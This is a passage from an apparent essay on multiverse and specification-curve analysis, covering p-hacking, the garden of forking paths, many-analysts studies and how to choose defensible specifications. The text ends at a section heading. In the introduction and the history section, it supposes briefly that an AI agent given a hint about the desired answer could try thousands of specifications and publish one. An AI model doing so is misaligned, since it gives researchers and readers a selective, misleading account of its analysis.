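# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis when AI agents can run every defensible specification

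## Why one dataset allows many results

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher analyses one dataset in every defensible way and reports all the results. In the related specification-curve analysis, the researcher also plots the results in order of size and tests them together. Researchers usually analyse the data in just one way and publish that result.

A *fork* is a choice with two or more defensible options, such as which outliers to drop. An option is *defensible* if a competent critic would accept it as a valid way to test the stated question. A *specification* is one complete set of choices that turns raw data into a result. A small experiment can have dozens of specifications, and a large survey can have millions.

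Running every defensible specification used to be laborious. AI agents, here meaning language models that write and run code on their own, can now do it in hours for tens of dollars a paper. They can just as cheaply search the specifications for a result that somebody wants.

### One experiment, from records to result

A small, deliberately silly experiment shows where a study's analysis can branch. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to find evidence for the necessarily false claim that listening to a song makes people younger by date of birth. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2014) explain in *Data from Paper “False-Positive Psychology”* that they chose age because it seemed impossible to change, even through measurement error.

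University of Pennsylvania undergraduates listened to a song through headphones and then filled in a questionnaire. The published account of the experiment covered 20 students, some of whom had heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles and the rest "Kalimba", an instrumental. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, the average age was 20.1 in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other group. The p-value was .040, which means that if the song had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about 4% of such experiments. By the usual convention, anything under 5% is "statistically significant", so the experiment apparently showed that hearing the Beatles song made students nearly a year and a half younger.

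The same researchers then published what they had left out. Thirty-four students had taken part, but the researchers had dropped the 14 who heard "Hot Potato", a children's song by The Wiggles. They had also checked the results after every session of about ten students, with no plan for when to stop.

A researcher could also choose among outcomes. *False positive psychology*, an online codebook for the records, lists 17 variables for each student, including political orientation, a guess about a Canadian quarterback and an answer to "How old do you feel?" The Beatles group reported feeling older, but the difference was not significant (p = .168). Answers ranged from "very young" to "very old", and a researcher could code them from 1 to 5 or split them into "old" and "not old".

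The last choice was the model, which adjusted for father's age, supposedly to account for differences in age between the students at the start. Without this covariate (a variable that an analyst adjusts for), the averages were 20.3 and 21.2, and the p-value rose from .040 to .33, so the whole finding depended on including it.

With date of birth as the outcome, an analyst can compare the Beatles group with the "Kalimba" group, the "Hot Potato" group or both pooled, and can include or omit each of father's age, mother's age and gender. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications from 34 students. Allowing felt age as an alternative outcome would double the number to 48, but a critic could fairly object that feeling older and being older are different quantities. The exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate is its *estimand*, and disputes about which specifications belong together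 are often about the estimand.

Most analysis choices look innocent, unlike controlling for father's age, which looks suspicious once the reader knows the story. Simmons and colleagues reviewed roughly 30 *Psychological Science* articles to see how researchers decide which reaction times to discard. They found six cut-offs for "too fast", some between 100 and 300 milliseconds and others based on statistical rules. They also found twelve for "too slow", some between 1,000 and 5,000 milliseconds and others based on different rules. Together these give 72 ways to clean the same data. None is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them after the fact.

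### What the freedom does to error rates

Simmons and colleagues called these open decisions *researcher degrees of freedom*. Running many analyses on the same data and reporting only the significant ones is *p-hacking*, a term that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) trace to a later paper of their own. It is a form of selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. P-hacking can happen without bad faith. In their 2011 paper, they attribute it to real ambiguity about the right choice and the desire for a significant result, and they include themselves among the researchers who had done it.

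If there is no effect to find, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty. The chance that 20 independent tests all avoid a false positive is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. With 14 tests, that chance already exceeds 50%.

Specifications of one dataset are not independent, though. They reuse the same people and mostly the same measurements, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and fewer datasets produce a false positive than the formula implies. If 20 tests always agree, they amount to one test, and the chance of at least one false positive is 5%. A real study's chance falls between 5% and 64%, depending on how closely its specifications resemble each other.

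Simmons and colleagues simulated realistic cases. For each case, they drew 15,000 random samples, starting from two groups of 20 with no true difference between them, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a significant result.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives at p < .05 | At p < .01 |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two outcomes (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
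| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first test | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Whether to adjust for gender or look for an interaction with it | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The outcome and the extra people | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The outcome, the extra people and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The case with two outcomes involves three tests. Because the tests are correlated, they produce a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. No single freedom in the table looks alarming, but combining them raises the false-positive rate so much that a stricter threshold does not fix the problem. A researcher with all four freedoms still gets a false positive at p < .01 in more than a fifth of samples.

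The 61% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms to the full and counts an effect that differs between men and women as a success, so it is not an estimate of how much of psychology is false. Simmons and colleagues thought their figures might be too low, because the simulation left out some very common forks, such as outlier rules and longer lists of outcomes. They also found that a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each person per group and gives up at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results.

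### One test can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for a researcher who runs only one analysis. Their argument changed how people understood the problem.

A researcher who fixes the specification φ in advance computes the test *T*(*y*; φ) on the data *y*. A researcher who fishes for a result computes the test under many specifications and reports the best. Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers instead compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a single test whose specification depends on the data. If the data had come out differently, they would have run a different test, and it would have seemed just as reasonable.

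In one of their examples, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. Suppose there is no such effect and the sample has equal numbers of men and women. The researcher looks at the averages, notices that the expected pattern is stronger among the men, recalls a theory that men are more ideological, and tests only the men. If the pattern had been stronger among the women, the researcher could have cited a theory that women are more sensitive to context. In the simplest version of this habit, the researcher always tests the group with the larger difference, in either direction, so the result is significant whenever at least one of the two tests would have been. The false-positive rate is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as for someone who runs both tests and hides the worse one.

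Even a mechanical rule can make the analysis depend on the sample. Rubin (2017) describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it makes the scale less internally consistent in the sample at hand. The researcher would keep the question in some samples and drop it in others, without ever looking at a p-value.

Researchers accused of this tend to reply that they had their hypothesis all along. Beall and Tracy had reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. When Gelman criticised the study, they answered that they had tested one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this but objected that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. An effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days,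 while another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and discarded the other days.

Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to care how the analysis would have been done if the data had been different, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur. This seems right, though they admit it is odd to fault people for what they would have done with data they never saw, and nobody can prove such a charge. Forks in the analysis do the most harm in small, noisy studies of small effects, and little harm when effects and samples are large and measurement is precise.

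### Fixing the choice or reporting them all

One remedy is *preregistration*, a dated public record of hypotheses and analysis plans that researchers make before they see the data. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it fixes φ before *y* exists, so φ cannot depend on *y*. AsPredicted, a preregistration website that Simmons and colleagues launched in December 2015, asks eight questions, which cover the hypothesis, the main outcome and its measurement, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for outliers and exclusions, the sample size, and whether any data already exist. The song experiment would not have worked if the researchers had answered these questions honestly, because they would have had to name father's age, the third song and the stopping point in advance.

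Preregistration lets researchers explore the data while allowing readers to tell the exploration from the planned test. The two can give very different results. Gelman and Loken recount how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the study before publishing, with a large new sample and a fixed protocol. They estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it produced a p-value of .59.

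Preregistration is limited because it has to happen before researchers have studied the data. Gelman and Loken say it hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because they work with election and opinion data that they and others have already studied many times. Simmons and colleagues are much keener on preregistration, but they make a similar allowance in their 2018 article. They say that researchers who analyse existing data should show that a result holds up under many equally valid specifications.

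In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists every defensible φ, computes the result under each and publishes them all. Lonsdorf and Azevedo, in *Multiverse analysis*, distinguish a *data multiverse*, which varies the processing of the raw records, from a *model multiverse*, which varies the statistical model. A multiverse analysis of the song experiment would have shown readers the p-value of .040 beside the .33 and some two dozen others, and that father's age made the difference.

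Preregistering a test at the 5% level keeps its false-positive rate at 5%, but a single planned result doesn't show what other defensible specifications would have produced. A multiverse analysis does, though someone still has to decide which specifications to include.

### Where the idea came from

Economists were the first to complain about selective reporting. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described colleagues who fitted perhaps thousands of models and reported the one or two they liked. Leamer distinguished sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the data grow, from uncertainty due to a wrong model, which does not. The usual standard error covers only sampling uncertainty. Leamer's slogan, "The mapping is the message," meant that researchers have a duty to show how their assumptions lead to their conclusions.

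Leamer's example was the death penalty. A plain regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of seven. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables the model had to include, and calculated the most extreme estimates each could reach by changing how the other variables entered the model. A researcher who insisted only on the punishment variables could get estimates from about 1 to 23 murders prevented per execution. One who saw murder as a product of poverty could get estimates from 26 prevented to 12 caused. Three of the five could get estimates in either direction. Leamer concluded that the data could not support any belief about deterrence.

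*What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* replied that Leamer's bounds add no information beyond that in traditional tests and are just as arbitrary as the selective reporting they were supposed to replace. Every later version of the idea has faced the same charge of arbitrariness, because somebody always has to decide which variables are open to doubt.

Epidemiologists developed a similar idea, called "vibration of effects". In *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) used an American health survey to study how 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables relate to death from any cause. They measured how much each association changed when they adjusted for different combinations of 13 other variables. Including or excluding each of the 13 gives 8,192 possible models per association.

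The two current names came soon after. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson posted *Specification Curve* as a working paper in November 2015. The term "multiverse analysis" comes from a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, who reanalysed a study of fertility and political attitudes. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman look back on that paper, which Gelman co-wrote, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* The 2016 paper contained 120 to 210 specifications per outcome, and Steegen and colleagues expected typical multiverses to be smaller. Later multiverses have included thousands and even billions of specifications.

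Leamer also remarked that once a researcher has settled the range of assumptions, a computer can take over the inference completely. In 1983 that described what was possible in principle. Researchers can now run every specification with little effort, and it is an open question what this will change. It lets them publish the whole set, but it also makes it easy for a dishonest researcher, or an AI agent with a hint about the desired answer, to try thousands of specifications and publish one. Experimenters in AI alignment research, which studies whether AI systems do what their developers intend, therefore have to decide whether to commit to one specification in advance, run them all, or do both.

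## What happened when many teams analysed the same data

A researcher listing the possible choices in an analysis can list only the ones that come to mind. In a *many-analysts study*, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, each in whatever way it thinks best, and the organisers compare the answers. This shows which choices people make in practice and how much a result depends on who did the analysis.

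### Four datasets and 336 teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered about 2,000 players from the top men's leagues of four European countries and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people rated each player's skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

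The teams' results were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning 31% higher odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Players get a red card in about 0.43% of their games, and a difference of that size would raise the chance to about 0.56%. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for players with darker skin, and the other nine found no significant difference. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of covariates.

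Brain imaging involves even more choices, because analysts have to clean and align the scans before they can test anything. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same scans. No two teams processed the data the same way. The teams often disagreed about whether a hypothesis was right, even when their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar.

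In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test a disputed claim from social science, that more immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Although the teams used the same data, their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

In *Nonstandard Errors*, a finance paper and the largest of the four studies, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. The work took about 27 person-years.

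### Standard and nonstandard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the same analyst drew new samples and analysed each one in the same way. Menkveld and colleagues use *nonstandard error* to mean how much the estimate would vary if different researchers analysed the same sample.

Suppose an estimate has a standard error of 2, and estimates from different teams have a standard deviation of 2, called the nonstandard error. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the total uncertainty is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. A reader who sees only the published standard error underestimates the uncertainty by almost 30%. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but need not shrink the nonstandard error, much as Leamer said of uncertainty due to a wrong model. Menkveld and colleagues found that nonstandard errors were sizable and that participants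 underestimated them.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) re-examines 1,253 models of the immigration data from 71 of the teams. Each model estimates how much public support for social programmes changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The 10th-percentile estimate was a fall of 7.1 points (standard error 1.9), and the 90th-percentile estimate was a rise of 5.2 points (standard error 1.1). The gap between them is 12.3 points, more than six times the larger standard error.

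Most of the estimates were small and clustered around zero, and a range from "large negative" to "large positive" describes the tails. The task may have contributed to the clustering, because every team had to start by reproducing a published analysis that found no effect. But the models below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, a fifth of the total, imply effects big enough to matter for policy. A reader who saw only one paper reporting such an effect could not tell that it was unusual.

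### A hundred published claims

These four studies could exaggerate the problem if their organisers chose questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. To address this, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

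To compare the results, Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. They used a strict standard, counting two results as the same only if they were within 0.05 of each other.

| Measure of agreement with the original study | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.20 | 57% |
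| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that reached the opposite conclusion | 2% |
| Claims on which every reanalyst agreed with the original | 34% |
| Claims on which more than half of the reanalysts agreed | 80% |

Analysts rarely contradicted the direction of a published claim, but they often disagreed about its size, and about a quarter of the time they failed to confirm it. The disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. Aczel and colleagues found that all five analysts agreed with the original on 34% of claims, compared with the roughly 22% expected if each analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing.

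All the reanalysts agreed with the original study on 47% of the experimental claims and 27% of the observational ones. An experimenter controls how the data arise and usually has fewer variables to choose from, so there are probably fewer analytic choices to make. Larger samples didn't help, since studies whose effect sizes matched on reanalysis were about as large as those whose effect sizes didn't.

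The original effects also tended to be larger than those from the reanalyses, with a mean of 0.73 against 0.49 and a median of 0.43 against 0.35. Original authors may have favoured specifications with large effects, or reanalysts may have favoured ones with small effects. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce this gap but to do little about the disagreement between analysts.

The design has weaknesses that could bias the results in different directions. Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose data they could not get or whose original numbers they could not reproduce, so the remaining studies may have been unusually sound. The reanalysts could see the original papers, which may have led them to use the same methods, though some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts per claim can also miss much of the variation in results.

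### Different questions behind one sentence

The red-card teams may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Two sociologists in Munich read the teams' reports and identified at least four interpretations of the task. Some teams took it literally and compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players receive red cards, which requires no adjustment. Most were looking for racial bias, so they needed to compare players who were alike in other respects, such as position, since defenders get more red cards. Others looked for the model that best predicted red cards and checked whether it included skin tone. A few tried unorthodox methods to widen the range of results.

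These are different estimands and require different covariates. For example, goals scored may help predict red cards, but a player who is sent off can't score for the rest of the match. Goals are therefore partly a consequence of red cards, and adjusting for goals would distort an estimate of racial bias.

The sociologists then chose the question about bias and ran a multiverse analysis. Age, height and weight could each be left out or included as a straight line or a curve. Position could be left out or have 5 or 12 categories. The model could include club, country or neither, and could include or omit the player's share of victories. These choices give 3⁵ × 2 = 486 specifications. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. All 486 estimates were above 1.

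This comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the 486 specifications were variations on one kind of regression. They left out the teams' coding mistakes and most of the differences in their statistical methods. More convincingly, the standard deviation was 0.10 among ten teams that had clearly been studying racial bias, so much of the original spread does seem to come from the ambiguous question.

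Even with a clear question, only 68% of the 486 estimates were significant, almost the same share as among the original teams (20 of 29, or 69%). The effect is presumably close to the limit of what these data can detect, so small changes in the specification determine whether an estimate is significant. Counting significant results can therefore make analysts look divided when their estimates nearly agree.

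The narrow range also did not prove that referees are biased, because the data lacked some important variables, including the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch. The sociologists calculated that a missing variable with fairly weak links to both skin tone and red cards could make the effect insignificant, and they thought such variables probably exist. Every specification in a multiverse can share the same error if the data lack what is needed to correct it.

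### Skill, mistakes and combinations of choices

Differences in analysts' skill do not appear to explain much of the spread in results. In the red-card study, Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither expertise nor other teams' ratings of an analysis readily explained its result. Expertise also barely predicted the results in the immigration study. Aczel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by self-rated statistical expertise, but this was a weak test because most of their analysts rated themselves highly.

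In the finance study, by contrast, nonstandard errors were smaller for work that was easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly, and they shrank when Menkveld and colleagues added stages of peer review. Careless work therefore probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In the red-card study, the analysts ranged from bachelor's students to full professors, and some teams admitted using methods they considered flawed, for reasons such as lack of time. A journal might have rejected some of those analyses.

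The remaining possible explanation for the differing results is the many small decisions that analysts make without a strong reason either way. Breznau and colleagues recorded the decisions in each team's workflow and tried to predict the results from them, but more than 90% of the variance remained unexplained, which they called a "hidden universe of uncertainty".

Borjas and Breznau attribute the variation in results mostly to combinations of decisions rather than to single decisions. For example, a team could measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net migration per year). Using the flow might raise the estimate for one set of countries and lower it for another. An analysis that assigns the choice one average effect would then put that effect near zero, even though the choice changed both estimates. They cite a later simulation of the immigration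 multiverse, in which interactions between choices explained much of the variation.

### Researchers' views on immigration

Analysts might also choose, knowingly or not, specifications that favour what they already believe. Silberzahn and colleagues found little sign of this in the red-card study, and Breznau and colleagues found little in the immigration study. Borjas and Breznau later concluded that the immigration teams did tend to choose specifications that favoured their beliefs.

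Before seeing any data, each researcher rated whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Borjas and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2. That gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones. Of the models from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% showed a significant negative effect of immigration on support for social programmes and 3.7% a significant positive one. For pro-immigration teams, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%.

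The averages were closer, at −1.9 percentage points for anti-immigration teams and +1.4 for pro-immigration teams. (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* [Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026] puts the gap at 2.8 points among 42 of the teams, which it uses as a benchmark for AI agents.) After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap grew to 8.5 points (p = .008).

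They say the 2022 result differed from theirs because the earlier analysis held researchers' specification choices constant when testing the effect of their views. If views influence results through those choices, holding the choices constant removes the effect being tested. It is like asking whether a diet helps people lose weight after adjusting for how many calories they ate.

Borjas and Breznau traced about two thirds of the gap to combinations of five decisions, such as whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and which countries to include. They scored each combination by the average estimate of all the models that used it, and showed that anti-immigration teams chose combinations with lower scores. This is partly circular, because only anti-immigration teams used the lowest-scoring combinations, so their own results set those scores.

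Reviewers who saw descriptions of the models but not the results rated the work of moderate teams above that of the other two groups. Borjas and Breznau note that the reviewers may have preferred conventional models, which tended to find no effect.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged the main finding. The two sociologists had earlier blamed the spread of results in the red-card study on its ambiguous question. This time they reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but argued that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis.

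The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains how this could happen. Borjas and Breznau's model gave each category of academic background its own adjustment, and four teams were alone in their categories. Each of those adjustments completely absorbed the lone team's result, so the four teams couldn't influence the estimated effect of researchers' views. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams counted towards the estimate, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they defined the outcome and weighted the models as in the 2022 study.

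Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. The small number of teams behind the finding matters more than whether "error" is the right word. The large gap appears only after an adjustment for discipline, and it loses significance when four more teams are counted. The result is too fragile to establish that researchers' views shaped their estimates. It is not good evidence of neutrality either, since a comparison with only nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a real effect.

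### Many teams or one team's multiverse

A many-analysts study captures variation that one team can't simulate, including analytic choices the team would never have thought of, rival readings of the question and ordinary mistakes. It also shows how many analysts make each choice. A multiverse analysis usually gives every specification equal weight, so one that hardly any analyst would choose counts as much as the standard approach.

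A team running its own multiverse can find out which choice made the difference by changing one decision and keeping the rest. Comparing the results of two independent teams won't reveal this, because the teams may differ in ten decisions at once. The red-card reanalysis used a multiverse to identify the player's club as the most influential covariate; including it lowered the estimated effect by about 0.12 on average. The analyst can also keep the estimand fixed and work with confidential data that outside teams are not allowed to see. Before AI agents, a multiverse also took far less labour than a study with many teams, as the 27 person-years of the finance study suggest.

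But one team's multiverse reflects that team's idea of what is defensible, as in the immigration dispute. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 combinations of their own modelling choices and found an effect of researchers' views, significant at the 10% level, in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models on the same teams' results. According to the passages quoted in the blog post, only Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants gave a significant positive effect. Both pairs could say they had tested the finding under many reasonable specifications, but they reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about which specifications were reasonable.

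## Deciding which analyses belong in the set

No procedure can rule out disputes about which specifications are reasonable, like the one between the two pairs of immigration researchers. But if researchers build the set in a fixed order and give a reason at each step, a critic can at least see exactly what to object to. The order is:

1. Fix the estimand (in the song experiment, the effect on age by date of birth).
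2. List the forks, from the raw records to the final model.
3. List the defensible options at each fork.
4. Combine the options in every possible way.
5. Remove combinations that are inconsistent, invalid or redundant.

Simonsohn and colleagues set three criteria for including a specification. It has to fit the theory, the researcher has to expect it to be statistically valid, and it must not be redundant with another specification in the set. Their example of redundancy is transforming a variable *x* as log(*x* + 1) and as log(*x* + 1.1). Either may be fine, but the set should contain only one.

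They expect competent researchers to disagree about the first two criteria, and they picture each researcher drawing a circle around the specifications he or she accepts. Two researchers who publish opposite results may have drawn nearly the same circle and reported results from different specifications inside it. In that case, publishing the results of every specification in both circles would mostly end the disagreement. If the circles barely overlap, publishing all the results would show that their disagreement comes mainly from theory or method, not selective reporting.

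A combination of options may not be defensible even when each option is defensible alone. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, gives the example of a strict outlier rule and a complex model, which may produce unstable results when used together on a small sample. The order of steps can matter too, so researchers have to check each order they allow. Short and colleagues advise publishing the list of removed combinations, with reasons, because the removals also affect the result.

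### Fertility and religion in 120 specifications

Steegen and colleagues (2016) used this procedure to reanalyse two studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of the menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value for the interaction between fertility and relationship status was .012 in Study 1, with 275 women, and .004 in Study 2, with 502.

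Steegen and colleagues found five forks in the processing of the data.

| Fork | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle days that count as high and low fertility | Five pairs of ranges, such as days 7–14 against 17–25, or days 9–17 against all others | 5 |
| Estimate of when the next period will start | From the dates of the last two periods, from the woman's usual cycle length, or (Study 2 only) from her own prediction | 2 or 3 |
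| Women who are "dating or involved with only one partner" | Count them as single, count them as in a relationship, or drop them | 3 |
| Women with irregular cycles | Keep them, drop them by calculated cycle length, or drop them by reported cycle length | 3 |
| Women unsure of their dates | Keep them or drop them | 2 |

For Study 1 this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but some are inconsistent. If an analyst excludes women based on their reported cycle length, it makes little sense to then estimate the remaining women's next periods from a calculated length. Thirty combinations do this and another 30 do the reverse, so removing them leaves 120. In Study 2, the same rule cuts 270 combinations to 210.

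In Study 1, only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant result, and six would be expected if fertility had no effect. The published p-value of .012 was correct for the one behind it, but almost any other specification would have given a nonsignificant result. Steegen and colleagues thought the effect too fragile to take seriously.

Study 2 was harder to interpret, with 88 of 210 specifications significant for religiosity. The choice that mattered most was how to classify women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one with a steady boyfriend. When Steegen and colleagues counted these women as being in relationships, most results were not significant. When they counted them as single or dropped them, the result depended on which days were counted as fertile. Ranges starting on day 6 or 7 almost always gave a significant result,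 while comparing days 9–17 with all other days rarely did. Dropping women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates made little difference.

The same fork largely determined the result for social attitudes, such as views on moral issues, where 49% of specifications were significant. Steegen and colleagues found no clear pattern for voting preferences (46% significant) or donation preferences (57%), where any fork could change the result.

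They recommended that researchers shrink the set by removing the reasons for the forks, which they called "deflating" the multiverse. Better measurement and better theory can both do this. If the questions about relationships had been more precise, the third fork would not exist, and the sets would have had 40 and 70 specifications. Five definitions of the fertile days were available because no theory was precise enough to determine which was right, and a hormone test for ovulation would reduce the need to guess.

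Steegen and colleagues took their options from the original team's publications where they could, so the team would have difficulty calling them unreasonable. But Steegen and colleagues recognised that a count such as 88 of 210 is informative only if the options are about equally good. If new evidence showed that days 6–14 were the right fertile range, most of the remaining specifications would support the effect, whereas very few would if the evidence favoured days 9–17 over all other ranges.

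### Options that only look interchangeable

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers had been calling options "arbitrary" without checking. They sort forks by what researchers know about the options before running anything:

- At a Type E fork, there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. All of them belong in the set.
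- At a Type N fork, there is good reason to think the options are not equivalent. The researcher should leave out the worse ones, or analyse them separately if they answer another question of interest.
- At a Type U fork, nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or nobody knows which is better. The researcher should explore each option separately and compare the results.

Two options may not be equivalent because one is a worse measure. In a study of teenagers' well-being and screen use, the researchers had a 25-question scale with a reliability of about .80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores was signal and the rest was noise. But they also included more than 15,000 measures built from small subsets of those questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question has a reliability of .14 and four together .39. Noisy measures usually make effects look smaller,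 so a set full of them will tend to make a real effect look weak.

Specifications can also differ in precision. In a study of social class and generosity, different exclusion rules left samples of 114 to 300 people, and the smaller samples were more likely to miss an effect.

The most serious problem arises when options change the estimand, usually through the choice of covariates. Del Giudice and Gangestad show this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation causes depression and both cause fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation must be tired for another reason, and depression is a likely one. Within this group, less inflammation therefore tends to go with more depression, even though inflammation causes depression. An analysis that adjusts for fatigue is in effect comparing equally tired people, so its estimate of inflammation's effect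 on depression is biased. Fatigue is a *collider* here, meaning a common effect of the two variables under study, and an analyst who wants to know how one affects the other should not control for it.

In the simulation, the true direct effect of a one standard deviation rise in inflammation was a 0.20 standard deviation rise in depression. Del Giudice and Gangestad first built the set mechanically, by crossing 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four biological markers with all 16 combinations of four covariates (age, pain, fatigue and a genetic measure) and four outlier rules. This gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some positive and some negative. A reader would probably have concluded that inflammation has no reliable effect on depression.

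They then went through the forks one at a time, keeping the two best measures of inflammation and three outlier cut-offs, and fixing every covariate except fatigue. For fatigue, they pretended not to know the truth and considered a rival theory, in which inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression. Under that theory, an analyst who wants the direct effect of inflammation should adjust for fatigue. This left two sets of six specifications. Without adjustment for fatigue, all six estimates were significant and fell between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly. With adjustment, the estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01, and none was significant.

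The two small sets show that the conclusion depends on one question about cause and effect. The data fit both theories equally well, so reanalysing the data can't settle that question. Researchers would need other evidence, such as an experiment.

Del Giudice and Gangestad designed this example to make their point, and half of the 1,216 specifications adjusted for the collider. They also concede that most researchers who saw the full specification curve would notice that the sign depended on adjusting for fatigue. A mixed set misleads mainly when researchers summarise it with one number, such as a median or a percentage, which is tempting when the set is large. If an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only 1 of the 32 possible specifications uses the better option throughout.

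Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice to leave out inferior options conflicts with that of Steegen and colleagues, who wanted a multiverse to contain every plausible option, not only the most plausible ones. It also gives researchers back some of the freedom that a multiverse analysis was supposed to remove, since they can call any unwelcome option inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad had a stake in this, because another team had used a multiverse analysis to dispute their work on how women's preferences for men's bodies change over the menstrual cycle. They reply that researchers must support each classification with evidence or theory, and that the evidence must not come from the result of interest. In their simulation, they judged a doubtful marker by how well it correlated with the other markers and ignored how well it predicted depression. This is a good rule for choosing between measurements,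 but evidence about causes is often scarcer, so many disputed covariates probably belong under Type U.

Covariates are a recurring problem in this literature. Patel and colleagues varied covariates that included heart disease and diabetes in their study of deaths. If an exposure kills people partly by causing diabetes, adjusting for diabetes should change the estimate, and that change is not a sign of instability. Simonsohn and colleagues say that disagreements about covariates tend to be about concepts rather than arbitrary details, yet they varied the covariates in their own demonstration, on whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people.

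In a randomised experiment the problem is smaller. The song a student heard could not have affected their father's age, so adjusting for his age changes the precision of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated. Adjusting for something measured after the song, such as the student's mood, could change that quantity.

### How near-duplicates distort a summary

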